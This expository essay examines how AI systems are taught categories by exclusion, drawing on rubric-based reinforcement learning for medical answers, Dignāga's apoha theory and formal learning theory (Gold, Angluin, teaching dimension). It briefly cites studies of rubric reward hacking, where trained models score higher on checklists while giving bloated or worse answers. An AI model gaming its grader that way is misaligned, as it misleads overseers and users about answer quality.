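# Teaching AI systems a category by negative examples, contrasts and exclusions

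## What does it mean to learn a category from what it excludes?

A machine learning system has learned a category when it can distinguish cases that belong to the category from cases that do not. A spam filter, for example, has learned "spam", and companies that build chatbots try to teach them "acceptable answer". The most familiar way to teach a category is to show the system examples of it. Developers can also show the system what the category excludes, through bad answers, pairs in which one answer is better than the other, or written rules that forbid something. Developers now train language models with all of these methods, often together.

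Teaching by exclusion is attractive because good answers are too varied to list, whereas the ways of going wrong may be fewer, or at least easier to describe. The first known version of the idea comes from the Buddhist logician Dignāga, who used it around 500 CE in a theory of what words mean. Cheng revived it in *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), which urges researchers working on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) to focus less on what people prefer and more on what they reject.

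### An acceptable answer to a medical question

HealthBench is a set of 5,000 medical conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. In one of them, a parent writes, "My baby has a fever." Two criteria apply. The reply should include a referral that is urgent enough without being alarmist, and plain enough that the parent doesn't miss it in the text. It should also either ask for the information the model needs, such as the baby's age, or give advice for each likely situation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of what happens when such criteria guide training, reports how two trained models replied. The language model that graded the replies judged that one, at 10,890 characters, met neither criterion and that the other, at 5,277, met both.

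The *target category* is the set of cases that a system should recognise or produce, here the acceptable answers to that parent. A *positive example* is a case labelled as in the category, and the shorter answer could serve as one. A *negative example* is a case labelled as outside it, like the longer answer. A *contrast pair* presents two such cases together, with one marked as acceptable or merely as better. These two answers would make a poor contrast pair because they differ in length, order and content all at once, so a learner could infer many different rules from them. A *near miss* is a negative example that differs from a positive one in a single relevant respect. For example, if an answer meets both criteria and its emergency referral is then moved from the first line to the last paragraph, the new version fails solely because of the referral's position.

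An *exclusion rule* is a general statement of what the system must not do, such as "do not bury the referral under material the parent did not ask for". It applies to any number of answers not yet written.

None of this evidence changes a chatbot until some training procedure puts it to use. Researchers call the model that writes the answers the *policy*, and treat it, as *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) does, as a map from each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. A *reward model* is a second model, which learns from human or AI judgements to give any answer a score. The usual sequence, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lays out in textbook form, starts with a model that can already answer questions. Developers collect judgements and fit the reward model to them. Then the policy writes answers, the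 reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the answers that scored well. In the fever study the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the algorithm made those above the average of the eight more probable and those below it less so. A low score thus works as a negative label, often on an answer that no human has ever seen. (In that study a language model with a checklist, or *rubric*, did the scoring in place of a reward model. The loop is otherwise the same.)

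Some cases remain that no label or rule covers. Every system still treats them somehow, and the rule it follows, explicit or not, is its *default*. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a clear example. The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and inserted a recommendation for an unwarranted, high-risk test. On a checklist that simply adds up points, the score rose by 0.3 on a scale of 100, less than the change of about one point from a harmless paraphrase. No criterion forbade the test, so recommending it lost no points. The researchers then sorted the same criteria into groups and gave each group a "failure clause", a sentence that names a condition under which the whole group earns no credit. With these clauses, the same insertion lowered the score by 5.8 points.

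A failure clause is an exclusion rule, and it clearly changes the penalty for a bad answer. It had a smaller effect on the models trained with it. They scored 36.8 out of 100 on the physicians' criteria, compared with 34.5 for models trained with checklists that left out the sentences explicitly stating the clauses. That difference is no larger than the variation between training runs.

One can also tighten the default instead of adding rules. When the researchers added a single criterion to every additive checklist, requiring the model to answer what the user asked and stay in scope, the trained model's score on the physicians' criteria rose from 26.0 to 34.2 (the untrained model scored 54.1). But a stronger judge reviewed a sample of the cases in which the untrained model's answers had failed the new criterion and found 52% of those verdicts unwarranted. Strict defaults produce *false negatives*,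 which are acceptable cases that training treats as outside the category.

### Negatives, comparisons and prohibitions

Papers in this field often group negative examples, comparisons and prohibitions together as "negative feedback". The three carry different information, and applying evidence about one to the others requires an argument.

A negative example places one case outside the category and leaves every other case open, but a comparison may not place any case inside or outside it. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the standard set-up, in which people pick the output they prefer from a pair and the reward model learns to predict the pick from the gap between its two scores. If one answer tells the parent of a feverish newborn to wait a week before calling a doctor and the other says to wait a day, the annotator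 has to choose the second, even though both are dangerous. If both answers are fine and the annotator picks the one that is a little warmer in tone, the cooler answer goes into the data as the loser, and it becomes a false negative if the training procedure treats losers as answers to avoid. Lambert describes this side of preference training as negative feedback, which fairly describes what the method does with losing answers but doesn't mean they were unacceptable.

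Unlike negative examples and contrasts, prohibitions are general. One sentence can cover more cases than any set of labels, provided that a person or a judge model can decide whether a given case falls under it. Prohibitions can also be hard to tell from requirements. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a checklist for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 50-year-old man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the blood, in the first four hours. Six of the seven items require something, such as the right formula or a recommendation of about 150 milliequivalents. The seventh is a "pitfall" with a negative weight, which penalises an answer that does not mention the risks of correcting the acidosis too fast. It is worded as a prohibition but works as a requirement to mention those risks, and it could move to the positive side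 of the list with no change in what it checks. A pitfall from the paper's chemistry set does rule something out, namely the assumption that a constant for ionic compounds directly determines the solubility of a covalent acid.

### A worked example: the interval from 5 to 7

A toy problem lets us measure how useful each kind of evidence is. A learner has to identify an unbroken run of whole numbers within the range from 1 to 10, inclusive. There are ten runs of length one, nine of length two, and so on down to one run of length ten, which makes 55 candidates. The correct run is 5 to 7.

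Each label, positive or negative, rules out the candidate definitions of the category that disagree with it. *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic* traces this view of learning to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1982 called the set of remaining candidates the *version space*. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) still uses this approach, keeping a set of candidate logical formulas and updating it after every label.

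Suppose the learner is told that 5 and 7 are in. The run must then start at 5 or lower, which gives five choices, and end at 7 or higher, which gives four, so 20 candidates remain. If the learner is instead told only the seven numbers that are out, the run must fit inside 5 to 7, which leaves six candidates. If it is told that 5 and 7 are in and that the near misses on either side, 4 and 8, are out, only one candidate remains.

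| Evidence | Candidates left | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | any single number | 1 to 10 |
| 5 and 7 are in | 20 | 5 to 7 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 to 4 and 8 to 10 are out | 6 | 5, 6 or 7 alone | 5 to 7 |
| 5 and 7 are in, 4 and 8 are out | 1 | 5 to 7 | 5 to 7 |

Positive and negative examples also leave the learner sure of different things. All 20 candidates that survive the positives contain 6, so the learner can be sure that 6 is in the category without a label for it, but it cannot be sure that any number is out. The seven negatives give it a complete list of the numbers that are out, but it cannot be sure that any number is in. Even 6, in the middle of the true run, appears in only four of the six remaining candidates.

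A learner that sees only positives or only negatives therefore needs a default for choosing an answer. The natural default is "take the smallest candidate" with positives and "take the largest" with negatives. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes the two in general form, as a pessimistic boundary that encloses only the observed positives and an optimistic boundary that excludes all the observed negatives. Both defaults give the right answer in the table only because the labels were so well chosen. With positives at 5 and 6, "take the smallest" gives 5 to 6 and wrongly excludes 7. If the label for 8 is missing from the negatives, "take the largest" gives 5 to 8 and wrongly includes 8. Swapping the defaults is worse. "Take the largest" after two positives returns all ten numbers, and "take the smallest" after seven negatives returns a three-way tie.

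In the medical case, the first default would accept only answers that closely resemble ones a physician had approved, and the second would accept whatever nobody had forbidden. A checklist that has no penalty for needless tests uses the second. A policy trained only on bad answers has a different default, its *prior*, which is the set of probabilities it gave to answers before that training began. Cheng relies on this prior, because when training makes wrong answers less likely, their probability moves to the alternatives the model already favoured. The quality of the result then depends on those alternatives.

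The learner in the toy problem can also use comparisons. If it is told that 7 is better than 8, and assumes only that a number inside the run never ranks below a number outside it, it can rule out the three runs that contain 8 but not 7. That leaves 52 candidates, whereas the labels "7 is in" and "8 is out" would have left seven. The comparison rules out fewer runs because both numbers could still be in, or both out.

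A single prohibition can replace several negative labels. "Nothing above 7" replaces three and "nothing below 5" replaces four, and together they leave the same six candidates as before. If the range grows from 10 to 1,000, the individual negatives increase from seven to 997, but two prohibitions are still enough. The two near misses and two positives are also still enough, but only because the learner knew from the start that the category is an unbroken run. If the category could be any set of numbers between 1 and 10, the same four labels would leave 64 candidates. Nobody has a comparable guarantee about the shape of a category like "acceptable answers to a worried parent".

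### Does exclusion spare us an endless list?

The main question from here on is whether specifying a category by exclusion spares us from listing instances without end. In the toy problem, "nothing below 5 and nothing above 7" replaces a long list of labels because it is general. "The numbers from 5 to 7" is a positive description and just as general, so it is easy to give exclusion too much credit. If prohibitions have an advantage over equally general statements of what is good, it must come from something other than generality. There might be fewer of them to write down, or people might find them easier to check and agree on.

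Cheng argues that a list of prohibitions could in principle be complete because errors are discrete. A judge can verify each one separately, and a factual error in one context remains an error in the next. Each added prohibition rules out more answers, until those that remain are all roughly acceptable. Cheng exempts helpfulness, creativity and tone, conceding that they may resist negative description. However, the supporting evidence mixes negative examples with prohibitions. One result comes from a method that penalises incorrect reasoning traces, which are negative examples. Another comes from Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticise its own output against written principles, which Cheng reads as mostly prohibitions. The success of penalising incorrect traces is weak evidence about whether anyone can write a complete list of prohibitions.

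Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that one can list what a good answer should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, but that the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false are much harder to list. In the checklists they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should include and 8.6% to things it should avoid or get right. Gunjal and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in practice. Removing the pitfalls from their checklists left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2%, and they suspect that useful pitfalls are hard to write because the writer must foresee how the model will fail. A language model wrote these pitfalls, so the result is weak evidence about what an experienced physician could do.

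The disagreement comes partly from the choice of examples. Cheng uses errors that can be named in advance, such as a wrong capital city or a request for malware. The failures that worry Mahmoud and colleagues include answers that are bad as a whole even though every sentence is permissible, such as a 10,890-character answer about a baby's fever.

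## Why was exclusion thought to escape the infinity of instances?

Dignāga's version of the claim is about words. The word "cow" applies to every past, present and future cow, and no teacher can point to them all, so it is not obvious how anyone learns what the word covers. Many of Dignāga's non-Buddhist contemporaries answered that the word applies to all cows because they share one real property, cowhood. Philosophers call such a property a *universal*. Dignāga denied that universals exist, so he had to explain how one word could apply to an unlimited number of separate animals with nothing real in common. He proposed that a word denotes its objects by excluding everything else. Scholars call this the theory of *apoha*, from the Sanskrit for "exclusion".

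The theory appears in the fifth chapter of the *Pramāṇasamuccaya*, a compendium of Dignāga's work on logic and knowledge. The Sanskrit original survives only in fragments. Pind (2009), in *Dignāga's Philosophy of Language*, translated the chapter from two Tibetan versions that he calls mediocre, with the help of an eighth-century Sanskrit commentary. (Pind's introduction places Dignāga in the seventh century, but Prueitt (2023), in *Apoha*, gives the late fifth to early sixth.)

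Much of the chapter attacks rival theories. Dignāga argues that a general word cannot denote individual things, the universal, the relation between the two, or a thing considered as the possessor of the universal. He then declares exclusion settled, though Pind points out that he has not yet formally proved it. The positive argument comes later, in verse 34 and his prose commentary on it.

### The argument in verse 34

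Dignāga treats understanding a word as a kind of inference. Someone who sees smoke infers fire, and someone who hears the word "tree" infers that the thing it refers to is a tree. Both inferences need a reliable connection, between smoke and fire or between the word and its objects. Indian logicians tested such connections in two ways. For words, *joint presence* means that the word applies to similar things, and *joint absence* means that it does not apply to dissimilar things. Katsura's *Dignāga on trairūpya Reconsidered* gives the example of "cow", which people apply to animals with a dewlap and certain other features, and withhold from animals without them.

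The argument has five steps:

1. A word can inform a hearer only if the hearer knows its connection with the things it denotes. Otherwise the hearer takes in nothing but the word itself.
2. Joint presence and joint absence are the means of establishing that connection.
3. Nobody can state that the word applies to each of the similar things, because they are infinite.
4. The dissimilar things are infinite too, but one can still state that the word does not apply to them, "through mere non-observation". It is enough that nobody has observed the word applied to such things.
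5. The connection therefore rests on joint absence, and a word denotes its objects by excluding the rest.

Dignāga still relies on positive examples. In verse 34 he also requires the learner to have observed the word applied to at least one member of its own class. Near the end of the chapter, he describes a teacher who points to a tree and says, "This is a jackfruit tree." According to Dignāga, the learner infers nothing at that moment, but receives a name and mentally connects it with the tree. As Pind reads the theory, the learner then uses non-observation to extend the name from this one tree to all jackfruit trees. Dignāga's method combines a positive example with a default that puts a thing outside the category if nobody has observed the word applied to things like it.

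Steps 3 and 4 differ less than they seem to. "People call every tree a tree" and "people call no pot a tree" are both general claims about an unlimited number of things. Dignāga accepts the claim about pots because no exception has turned up. By the same standard, he could accept the claim about trees, since nobody has observed a tree that competent speakers refuse to call a tree. Accepting a general claim until an exception appears makes the endless list unnecessary, and this works equally well for positive and negative claims.

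Dignāga has a better argument for joint absence, which does not depend on infinity. People use the word "tree" of śiṃśapās, which are one kind of tree, and of things composed of the element earth, since Dignāga counts every tree as earthen. Yet someone who hears the word is sure that the tree is earthen and unsure whether it is a śiṃśapā. Joint presence cannot explain this difference, because the word occurs with both. Joint absence explains it, because people use "tree" of things that are not śiṃśapās but never of things that are not earthen. The hearer's confidence depends on the lack of counterexamples, however many śiṃśapās he or she has heard called trees. This is a sound point about evidence, provided that there really are no counterexamples.

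### How can a word exclude everything else at once?

Even if non-observation is allowed as evidence, a critic might object that nobody could ever understand "cow" if it meant excluding every horse, pot and drop of water one by one. In verse 43 Dignāga replies that the speaker groups everything to be excluded under a single common property, so the word does not exclude a different property for each thing. Pind takes this common property to be that of being a non-cow, or generally a non-x.

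Dignāga illustrates this with the inference "It is a non-horse because it is horned." Someone who has never seen horns on a horse can draw this conclusion about a new animal without ruling out the white horses and then the others one at a time, and without having met every cow.

The earlier example of the whole numbers from 1 to 10, with 5 to 7 as the target category, shows how much the common property contributes. Suppose a teacher gives three labels: 6 is in, and 2 and 9 are out. If the category could be any set of numbers, 128 candidates remain. If the learner knows that the category is an unbroken run, 12 remain. If the learner already sorts the numbers into three kinds, 1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10, and knows that the category never splits a kind, only the right answer remains, because the label on 2 rules out 1 to 4 and the label on 9 rules out 8 to 10. The labels are the same in all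 three cases, but they rule out more candidates in the last because of the sorting, which the learner had before the lesson began.

Dignāga gives two accounts of where such sorting comes from. One relies on a hierarchy of terms, which Katsura reconstructs in *The Apoha Theory of Dignāga* (1979). "Knowable" is at the top, followed by "existent", "substance", "earthen" and "tree", with kinds of tree such as the śiṃśapā below. Terms directly under the same heading exclude each other, so "tree" excludes pots, which are also earthen. A term also excludes whatever the terms above it exclude, so "tree" excludes watery things because "earthen" does. "Tree" does not exclude "earthen" or "substance", which are true of every tree, and it leaves open which kind of tree the speaker means.

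A learner who knows the place of "tree" in this hierarchy can exclude all watery things without having examined any. But the hierarchy is a large body of positive knowledge about how kinds of things are arranged, and Pind traces it to the classification used by the Vaiśeṣika, a non-Buddhist school. He also finds that Dignāga never reconciles it with verse 34, where mere non-observation is enough for exclusion. In the verses on the hierarchy, a word excludes other things because their properties conflict with those of its own objects.

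Dignāga's other account appeals to ordinary usage. A critic asks why the word "colour" excludes tastes but not blue or yellow, even though blue and yellow are completely different. Dignāga answers that people use the word that way, and that he follows their usage without supposing that a real property lies behind it. He adds that believers in universals must also explain why colourness is present in blue and yellow but not in tastes. If they reply that colours are visible, then substances, numbers and sizes should count as colours, because people can see those too. Katsura concludes that, for Dignāga, we apply a word to a certain group of objects only because of accepted convention. On this account, convention has already grouped the objects before a learner starts to exclude any.

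### Must one know cows to know non-cows?

The best-known objection to the theory is that it is circular. If "cow" means "what is not a non-cow", a learner has to know which things are non-cows. But a non-cow is anything that is not a cow, so the learner must already know what cows are. Prueitt credits this objection to Uddyotakara, a philosopher of the Nyāya school, and says Kumārila, of the Mīmāṃsā school, refined it. In Kumārila's version, a negation requires something positive to negate.

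Kumārila argued that if the meanings of words were mere absences, nothing would distinguish one absence from another, and all words would be synonyms. He also argued that "exclusion of non-cows" is just another name for cowhood.

The complaint about synonyms leaves out part of Dignāga's view. He holds that a word denotes real things *as qualified by* the exclusion of others, and that "cow" and "dewlap" differ in what they exclude. But this reply is again open to the charge of circularity, because the difference between non-cows and non-dewlaps depends on the difference between cows and dewlaps. The complaint about renaming is harder to dismiss, since Dignāga says that exclusion has the standard attributes of a universal: it is one, it is permanent, and it extends to each individual. He thinks exclusion offers these advantages without the usual problem of real universals. A real universal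 would have to be a single thing somehow present in many cows at once, whereas an absence is not a thing and has no parts to distribute.

Pind, though sympathetic, concedes much of the circularity objection. He describes "non-cow" as a secondary term, derived from "cow" as a convenient way to refer to everything else. If so, nobody can work out what a cow is by starting from non-cows.

Dignāga wrote before Uddyotakara and Kumārila, so he never answered them, but he did answer an earlier critic who had objected that his theory allowed no first cognition. Dignāga agrees that there is none but denies that this is a problem, "because there is no beginning". In his view, language passes from speakers to hearers, who become speakers in turn, and this chain has no first link, so nobody ever had to work out what a cow is from a world that contained only unnamed things.

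This may be a fair answer about a language, but it does not help a learner who starts with nothing. A child must still learn a first word, even if the language never had one. The child also needs some way into the tradition, and the only way Dignāga describes is a teacher pointing to the jackfruit tree. Pointing breaks the circle only because it supplies a positive example. Dignāga may not have thought that any learner starts with nothing. In his discussion of sentences, he says that understanding depends on latent impressions from repeated practice, and Pind's translation adds, in brackets, that this practice took place in a former existence.

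An untrained neural network, whose weights are still random, has no such history. A language model trained on a large body of text is closer to the learner Dignāga had in mind, because it has learned from a great deal of usage before anyone labels an answer good or bad. Cheng relies on a model's prior, which depends on that earlier learning.

### The counterexample nobody has seen

Relying on non-observation can also exclude too much. Someone who has heard the name "jackfruit" applied to only one tree has never heard it applied to a mango tree, or to the jackfruit tree in the next village. Non-observation alone would exclude both. Pind's notes quote a verse in which Kumārila makes this kind of objection, arguing that nobody has observed a word applied everywhere, so nothing would remain for it to indicate. In the number example, a learner who hears that 6 is in the category and excludes every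 other number is left with only 6, and 5 and 7 become false negatives. Machine learning systems that treat unlabelled cases as negatives run the same risk.

Dignāga considers a version of this problem. People do not observe a general word such as "tree", used alone, denoting a particular kind of tree, so by his own principle the word ought to exclude śiṃśapās. He replies that people do observe it used of particular kinds when the context makes clear which kind the speaker means. This answer covers śiṃśapās that someone has already called trees. For the tree in the next village, he has to rely on the word "dissimilar" in his account of joint absence. The non-observation that matters is of the name applied to things *unlike* the first jackfruit tree, and the neighbouring tree is like it. But then the learner must be able to tell like from unlike before non-observation can exclude the right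 things.

Non-observation can also fail even when the learner has the right groups. The inference "It is a non-horse because it is horned" is only as reliable as the belief that no horse has horns, and seeing many hornless horses does not rule out a horned one. Historians associate this objection with Dharmakīrti, the seventh-century philosopher whose version of apoha became the standard one. Pind finds it only implied in the verse by Dharmakīrti that he discusses. That verse treats observation and non-observation as equally important, whereas Dignāga gave more weight to non-observation.

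Dignāga required a valid sign to be present in the case at hand, present in similar cases, and absent where the thing inferred is absent. Katsura notes that Dharmakīrti added the word "ascertained" to each condition. Under this stricter rule, a person who infers fire from smoke must know that smoke does not occur without fire, and not just have failed to find a case where it does.

Pind partly defends Dignāga by arguing that non-observation here means that other things are never present where the thing named is, so no non-tree is ever found where a tree is. He distinguishes this from a temporary failure to notice something, as when somebody has moved an object from its usual place. But the claim about trees is true by definition, so it does not help the learner decide which things are trees. If non-observation instead concerns how people use the word, it is informative but can be wrong. For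 someone learning a language, this risk is usually tolerable because other speakers correct mistakes. The objection matters more where nobody checks the excluded cases.

### Grouping things by what they do

Dharmakīrti also changed the account of how exclusion forms a category. He starts from the view that every real thing is unique. Prueitt explains that each thing therefore differs from infinitely many others and can be associated with infinitely many exclusions. A particular cow is not a horse, but it is also not any other cow, nor anything outside its field. Nothing in the cow itself determines which of these differences should mark the boundary of a category. Exclusion was supposed to remove the infinity of instances, but it introduces an infinity of possible exclusions.

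Dharmakīrti answers that the perceiver's goals and past experience determine which differences matter. Suppose a person who wants milk looks at a field of medium-sized, four-legged animals. The animals differ in countless ways, but if each can give cow's milk, the person can ignore the differences and call them all cows. Strictly speaking, the judgement is mistaken, because it treats different things as the same. It succeeds in practice as long as the animals called cows can actually give cow's milk. Dharmakīrti's own example is a set of herbs that all reduce fever, although they differ in composition and in how they act on the body.

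Observers with different goals group the same thing differently. In a scene that Prueitt takes from Dharmakīrti, an ascetic who looks at a dead body sees a reminder of death, while a dog sees food and a third visitor sees an object of desire. Each judgement is correct in that the body can have that effect. Habit also matters when the goal is unclear. A man whose father is also his teacher sees him coming and thinks "my father", because that is the more familiar description.

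This is a better reply to the charge of circularity than "there is no beginning". A learner can discover that an animal gives milk without having the concept of a cow. The learner can first group animals by that effect, then use the word to exclude whatever does not produce it. But no two pails of milk are exactly alike either, so the learner also needs some way to group the effects. According to Prueitt, Dharmakīrti relies here on imprints left in the mind by earlier experiences, which dispose a living being to judge certain things the same. The learner still brings a tendency to treat some differences as unimportant, and exclusion does not explain where that tendency came from.

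Dignāga's argument that exclusion spares us an endless list holds only if the excluded cases are already grouped, whether by a hierarchy of terms, a shared convention or an interest in milk. One statement can then rule out an unlimited number of cases. Without such a grouping, each negative example rules out only itself. The 2026 case for prohibitions in AI depends on the same condition.

*Metric learning*, a machine learning method, offers an analogy. It trains a network to represent inputs as points in a space so that similar inputs lie close together. Commonly, training pulls similar pairs together and pushes dissimilar pairs apart until a set distance, the margin, separates them. Hawley (2021), in *Wittgenstein and Hegel 'Embedded' in Metric Learning*, compares the dissimilar pairs to negation, which gradually refines knowledge in Hegel's philosophy. Hawley observes that with only dissimilar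 pairs, the points would move apart until every pair had cleared the margin, and then stop. No clusters would form, and the network would represent all inputs as equally unlike. Far-fetched negatives also have no effect on training, because those pairs are already beyond the margin. Hawley quotes Hegel's example of an absurd negation, "the rose is not an elephant".

The comparison is with Hegel rather than Dignāga, and pushing two points apart differs from excluding things from the meaning of a word, so the comparison is not evidence for or against apoha. It does illustrate concretely what negatives are like when nothing groups the cases. Hawley also describes newer methods that drop the negatives and only pull similar pairs together. They make each pair by altering a single input in ways that should leave its meaning unchanged, such as cropping a photograph. Whoever chooses those alterations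 decides which differences the network should ignore.

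## What can negative examples identify in principle?

Exclusion worked for Dignāga's learner only because something had already grouped the excluded things. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, represents the learner's prior knowledge as a *family*, the set of categories the learner considers possible. For a given family, one can prove whether positive examples, negative examples or both are enough to find the target category.

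The subject began with a 1967 paper by E. Mark Gold, who wanted a precise model of learning to speak a language. Gold treated a language as a set of strings, its grammatical sentences. Gold's proofs use nothing specific to grammar, so they also apply to sets of answers, photographs or whole numbers.

### Why positives alone can fail

Johnson (2004) clearly explains the set-up and the proof in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*. A learner receives an endless sequence of examples, one at a time, and after each one it guesses which category in the family is the target. Gold compared two ways of supplying the examples. A *text* contains only positives, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every member of the category appears at least once. An *informant* eventually supplies every possible item and labels each as in or out. The learner *identifies* a category *in the limit* if,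 whatever the order of the examples, it eventually guesses right and never changes its guess again. It doesn't have to know when this has happened. To identify a family, it must do this for every category in the family.

The family of all finite categories is learnable from a text. The learner guesses that the category consists of exactly the items seen so far, and once every member has appeared, that guess is correct and stays correct. Gold proved that adding a single infinite category makes the family unlearnable from a text.

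A small example shows why. Suppose the category is either the whole numbers from 1 up to some last number, or all the whole numbers. Suppose also that a learner can identify every category that stops. An adversary who chooses the examples can then make it fail on the one that doesn't:

1. The adversary presents 1 again and again. This is a legitimate text for the category that contains only 1, so the learner must eventually guess that category.
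2. The adversary then presents 2 and keeps repeating it. The examples now fit "1 to 2", so the learner must eventually switch to that.
3. The adversary goes on to 3, 4 and so on, each time waiting for the learner to switch.
4. The full sequence contains every whole number, so it is a legitimate text for "all whole numbers". But the learner has changed its guess infinitely often and never settled on that answer.

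If the learner stops switching and settles on "all whole numbers" at some stage, the adversary can repeat the numbers already presented forever, and the learner will be wrong about a finite category. Every possible learner therefore fails on some category in this family. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, point out that the result also covers the family of all regular languages, which are among the simplest that computer scientists study.

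The difficulty in Gold's theorem comes from nested categories. In the number example, if the learner guesses a category that is too large and contains the target, no positive example will ever contradict the guess. Dignāga had a different reason for thinking that positive examples could not fix the meaning of a word, which was that the instances are infinite. But Johnson notes that an infinite family of categories is trivially learnable if no two share a member, even if every category is infinite, since the first positive example identifies the target.

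The learner could instead treat non-observation as evidence, as Dignāga proposed. It might drop the hypothesis "all whole numbers" after seeing a thousand examples with none above 50. The philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that children could do something similar by predicting what adults will say and counting a failed prediction against the rule behind it. Johnson replies that Gold's theorem covers every learner, including those that treat absence as evidence. For any rule for treating absence as evidence, some misleading order of examples defeats it. Such a rule may still work well in ordinary life, where nobody withholds sentences to mislead a child.

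A learner can identify the target category from an informant, which eventually labels every item as a member or a non-member. The learner puts the candidate categories in a numbered list and always guesses the first one that agrees with all the labels so far. Any wrong candidate ahead of the target either omits a member of the target or includes an outsider, so the learner rejects it once the informant labels that item. Only finitely many candidates come before the target, so the learner reaches it after finitely many mistakes and then keeps it. With a text, which presents only members, the same method gets stuck on any earlier candidate that contains the whole target, because it never labels the outsiders in that candidate.

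The method works for every family whose categories fit in a numbered list, if the learner has unlimited powers of calculation. But Johnson reports that no computer program can identify the family of all categories whose membership a program can decide, even with labels.

### When positives are enough

In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition under which a learner can identify every category in a family from positive examples alone. Each category must have a *tell-tale*, a finite set of its members that no smaller category inside it fully contains. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can safely guess that category, because no smaller category inside it fits the examples.

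For example, one family contains the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. Some of these categories are nested, since every multiple of 4 is also a multiple of 2. Yet the number 2 alone is a tell-tale for the multiples of 2, because any other category in the family that contains 2 is larger. A learner can succeed by guessing the multiples of the smallest number it has seen. In Gold's kind of family, "all whole numbers" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers also fits inside a smaller category, the run from 1 to the largest number in the set.

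Angluin also found a simpler test, which is sufficient but not necessary. A family passes if each item belongs to only finitely many of its categories. The number 12, for instance, belongs only to the multiples of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 12, so this single example leaves six candidates out of infinitely many. Lange and colleagues describe a learner that uses this property by guessing the overlap of the remaining candidates.

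Angluin's condition would require a finite set of approved answers to a worried parent, chosen so that no narrower standard under consideration covers all of them. If one narrower standard is "acceptable and under 300 words", the set has to include a longer answer.

### Exchanging the labels

A negative example of a category is a positive example of its complement, the set of everything outside it. Every result about learning from positives therefore also applies to learning from negatives, with each category replaced by its complement. For example, a learner that sees only negatives can identify a family of categories exactly when a learner that sees only positives can identify the family of their complements.

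Negative examples alone are enough to learn the family that could not be learned from positive examples alone. The learner guesses "all whole numbers" until it sees a negative example, and after that it guesses the run that ends just below the smallest negative example so far. If the true run ends at 7, the number 8 must eventually appear as a negative example, and from then on the guess stays correct.

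Suppose a family contains every category that excludes a finite list of items and at least one that excludes infinitely many. By the mirror image of Gold's theorem, no learner can identify every category in this family from negative examples alone. A learner that has seen fifty bad answers cannot tell whether the bad answers end there or continue without limit, and no negative example can contradict a guess that excludes too much.

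The learner may still want a definite best guess at each stage. With positives, a unique smallest candidate exists if the family is *closed under intersection*, meaning that the overlap of any of its categories is also in the family. The smallest candidate is then the overlap of all the categories that contain the positives. With negatives, a unique largest candidate exists if the family is *closed under union*, meaning that merging any of its categories gives another category in the family. The largest candidate is then the result of merging all the categories that avoid the negatives.

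Many natural families have only one of these properties. For unbroken runs of numbers, as in the example of 5 to 7, the overlap of two runs is also a run, but merging two runs can leave a gap. If a learner hears only that 5 is out, "1 to 4" and "6 to 10" both remain possible, and neither contains the other. The reverse holds for a family of rules that each permit every temperature outside one forbidden band. Permitting whatever either of two rules permits shrinks the forbidden band to the part their bands share, while enforcing both rules can forbid two separate bands.

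If the labels are correct and the target is in the family, the smallest candidate can err only by excluding good cases and the largest only by including bad ones, as with the run from 5 to 7. A learner can always have a unique best guess and still never reach the right answer. Gold's number family is closed under both operations, yet a learner that takes the smallest candidate never reaches "all whole numbers".

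### How many examples a teacher needs

Gold's theorems concern what a learner can eventually identify. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, asked how few examples are enough when a helpful teacher picks them. They defined the *teaching dimension* of a family of categories as the number of labelled examples needed to teach its hardest member. The examples must rule out every other candidate in the family, so any learner that respects the labels will reach the target, whatever its defaults.

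Suppose there are *n* items and the category contains exactly one of them. The teacher can show that item as a positive, or can work through the other *n* − 1 as negatives. If the category contains everything except one item, the costs are reversed. Much also depends on whether the learner considers an empty or a complete category possible:

| What the learner considers possible | Target | Positives only | Negatives only |
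|---|---|---|---|
| One item | One item | 1 | *n* − 1 |
| One item, or nothing | One item | 1 | Never enough |
| One item, or nothing | Nothing | No positives exist | *n* |
| All but one | All but one | *n* − 1 | 1 |
| All but one, or everything | All but one | Never enough | 1 |
| All but one, or everything | Everything | *n* | No negatives exist |

Elimination requires the positive knowledge that at least one candidate belongs to the category. For example, if a learner knows that one of 1,000 possible answers to a factual question is right, rejecting 999 of them identifies it. If all 1,000 might be wrong, the remaining answer could be wrong too.

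Goldman and Kearns used the family "all but one, or everything" to show how many examples teaching can require in the worst case. The family has *n* + 1 categories and a teaching dimension of *n*, the highest possible for a family of that size. Removing the category "everything" lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

Most of these examples are needed because the learner must identify the category exactly. The family has a Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of only 1, a standard measure of how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right. The dimension is low because "everything" and "all but one" differ on a single item. Whether being approximately right is good enough depends on that item, which might be a fatal dose if the system gives medical advice.

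### What is "not class 3" worth?

Ordinary classification problems, such as deciding which of ten objects a photograph shows, lie between the extremes of one item and all but one. If the ten classes are equally likely, the label "it is class 3" reduces ten possibilities to one and carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits of information. The label "it is not class 3" leaves nine possibilities and carries log₂ (10/9), or 0.15 bits, about 1/22 as much. With two equally likely classes, each kind of label carries one bit. With 100, the positive label carries 6.64 bits and the negative one 0.0145.

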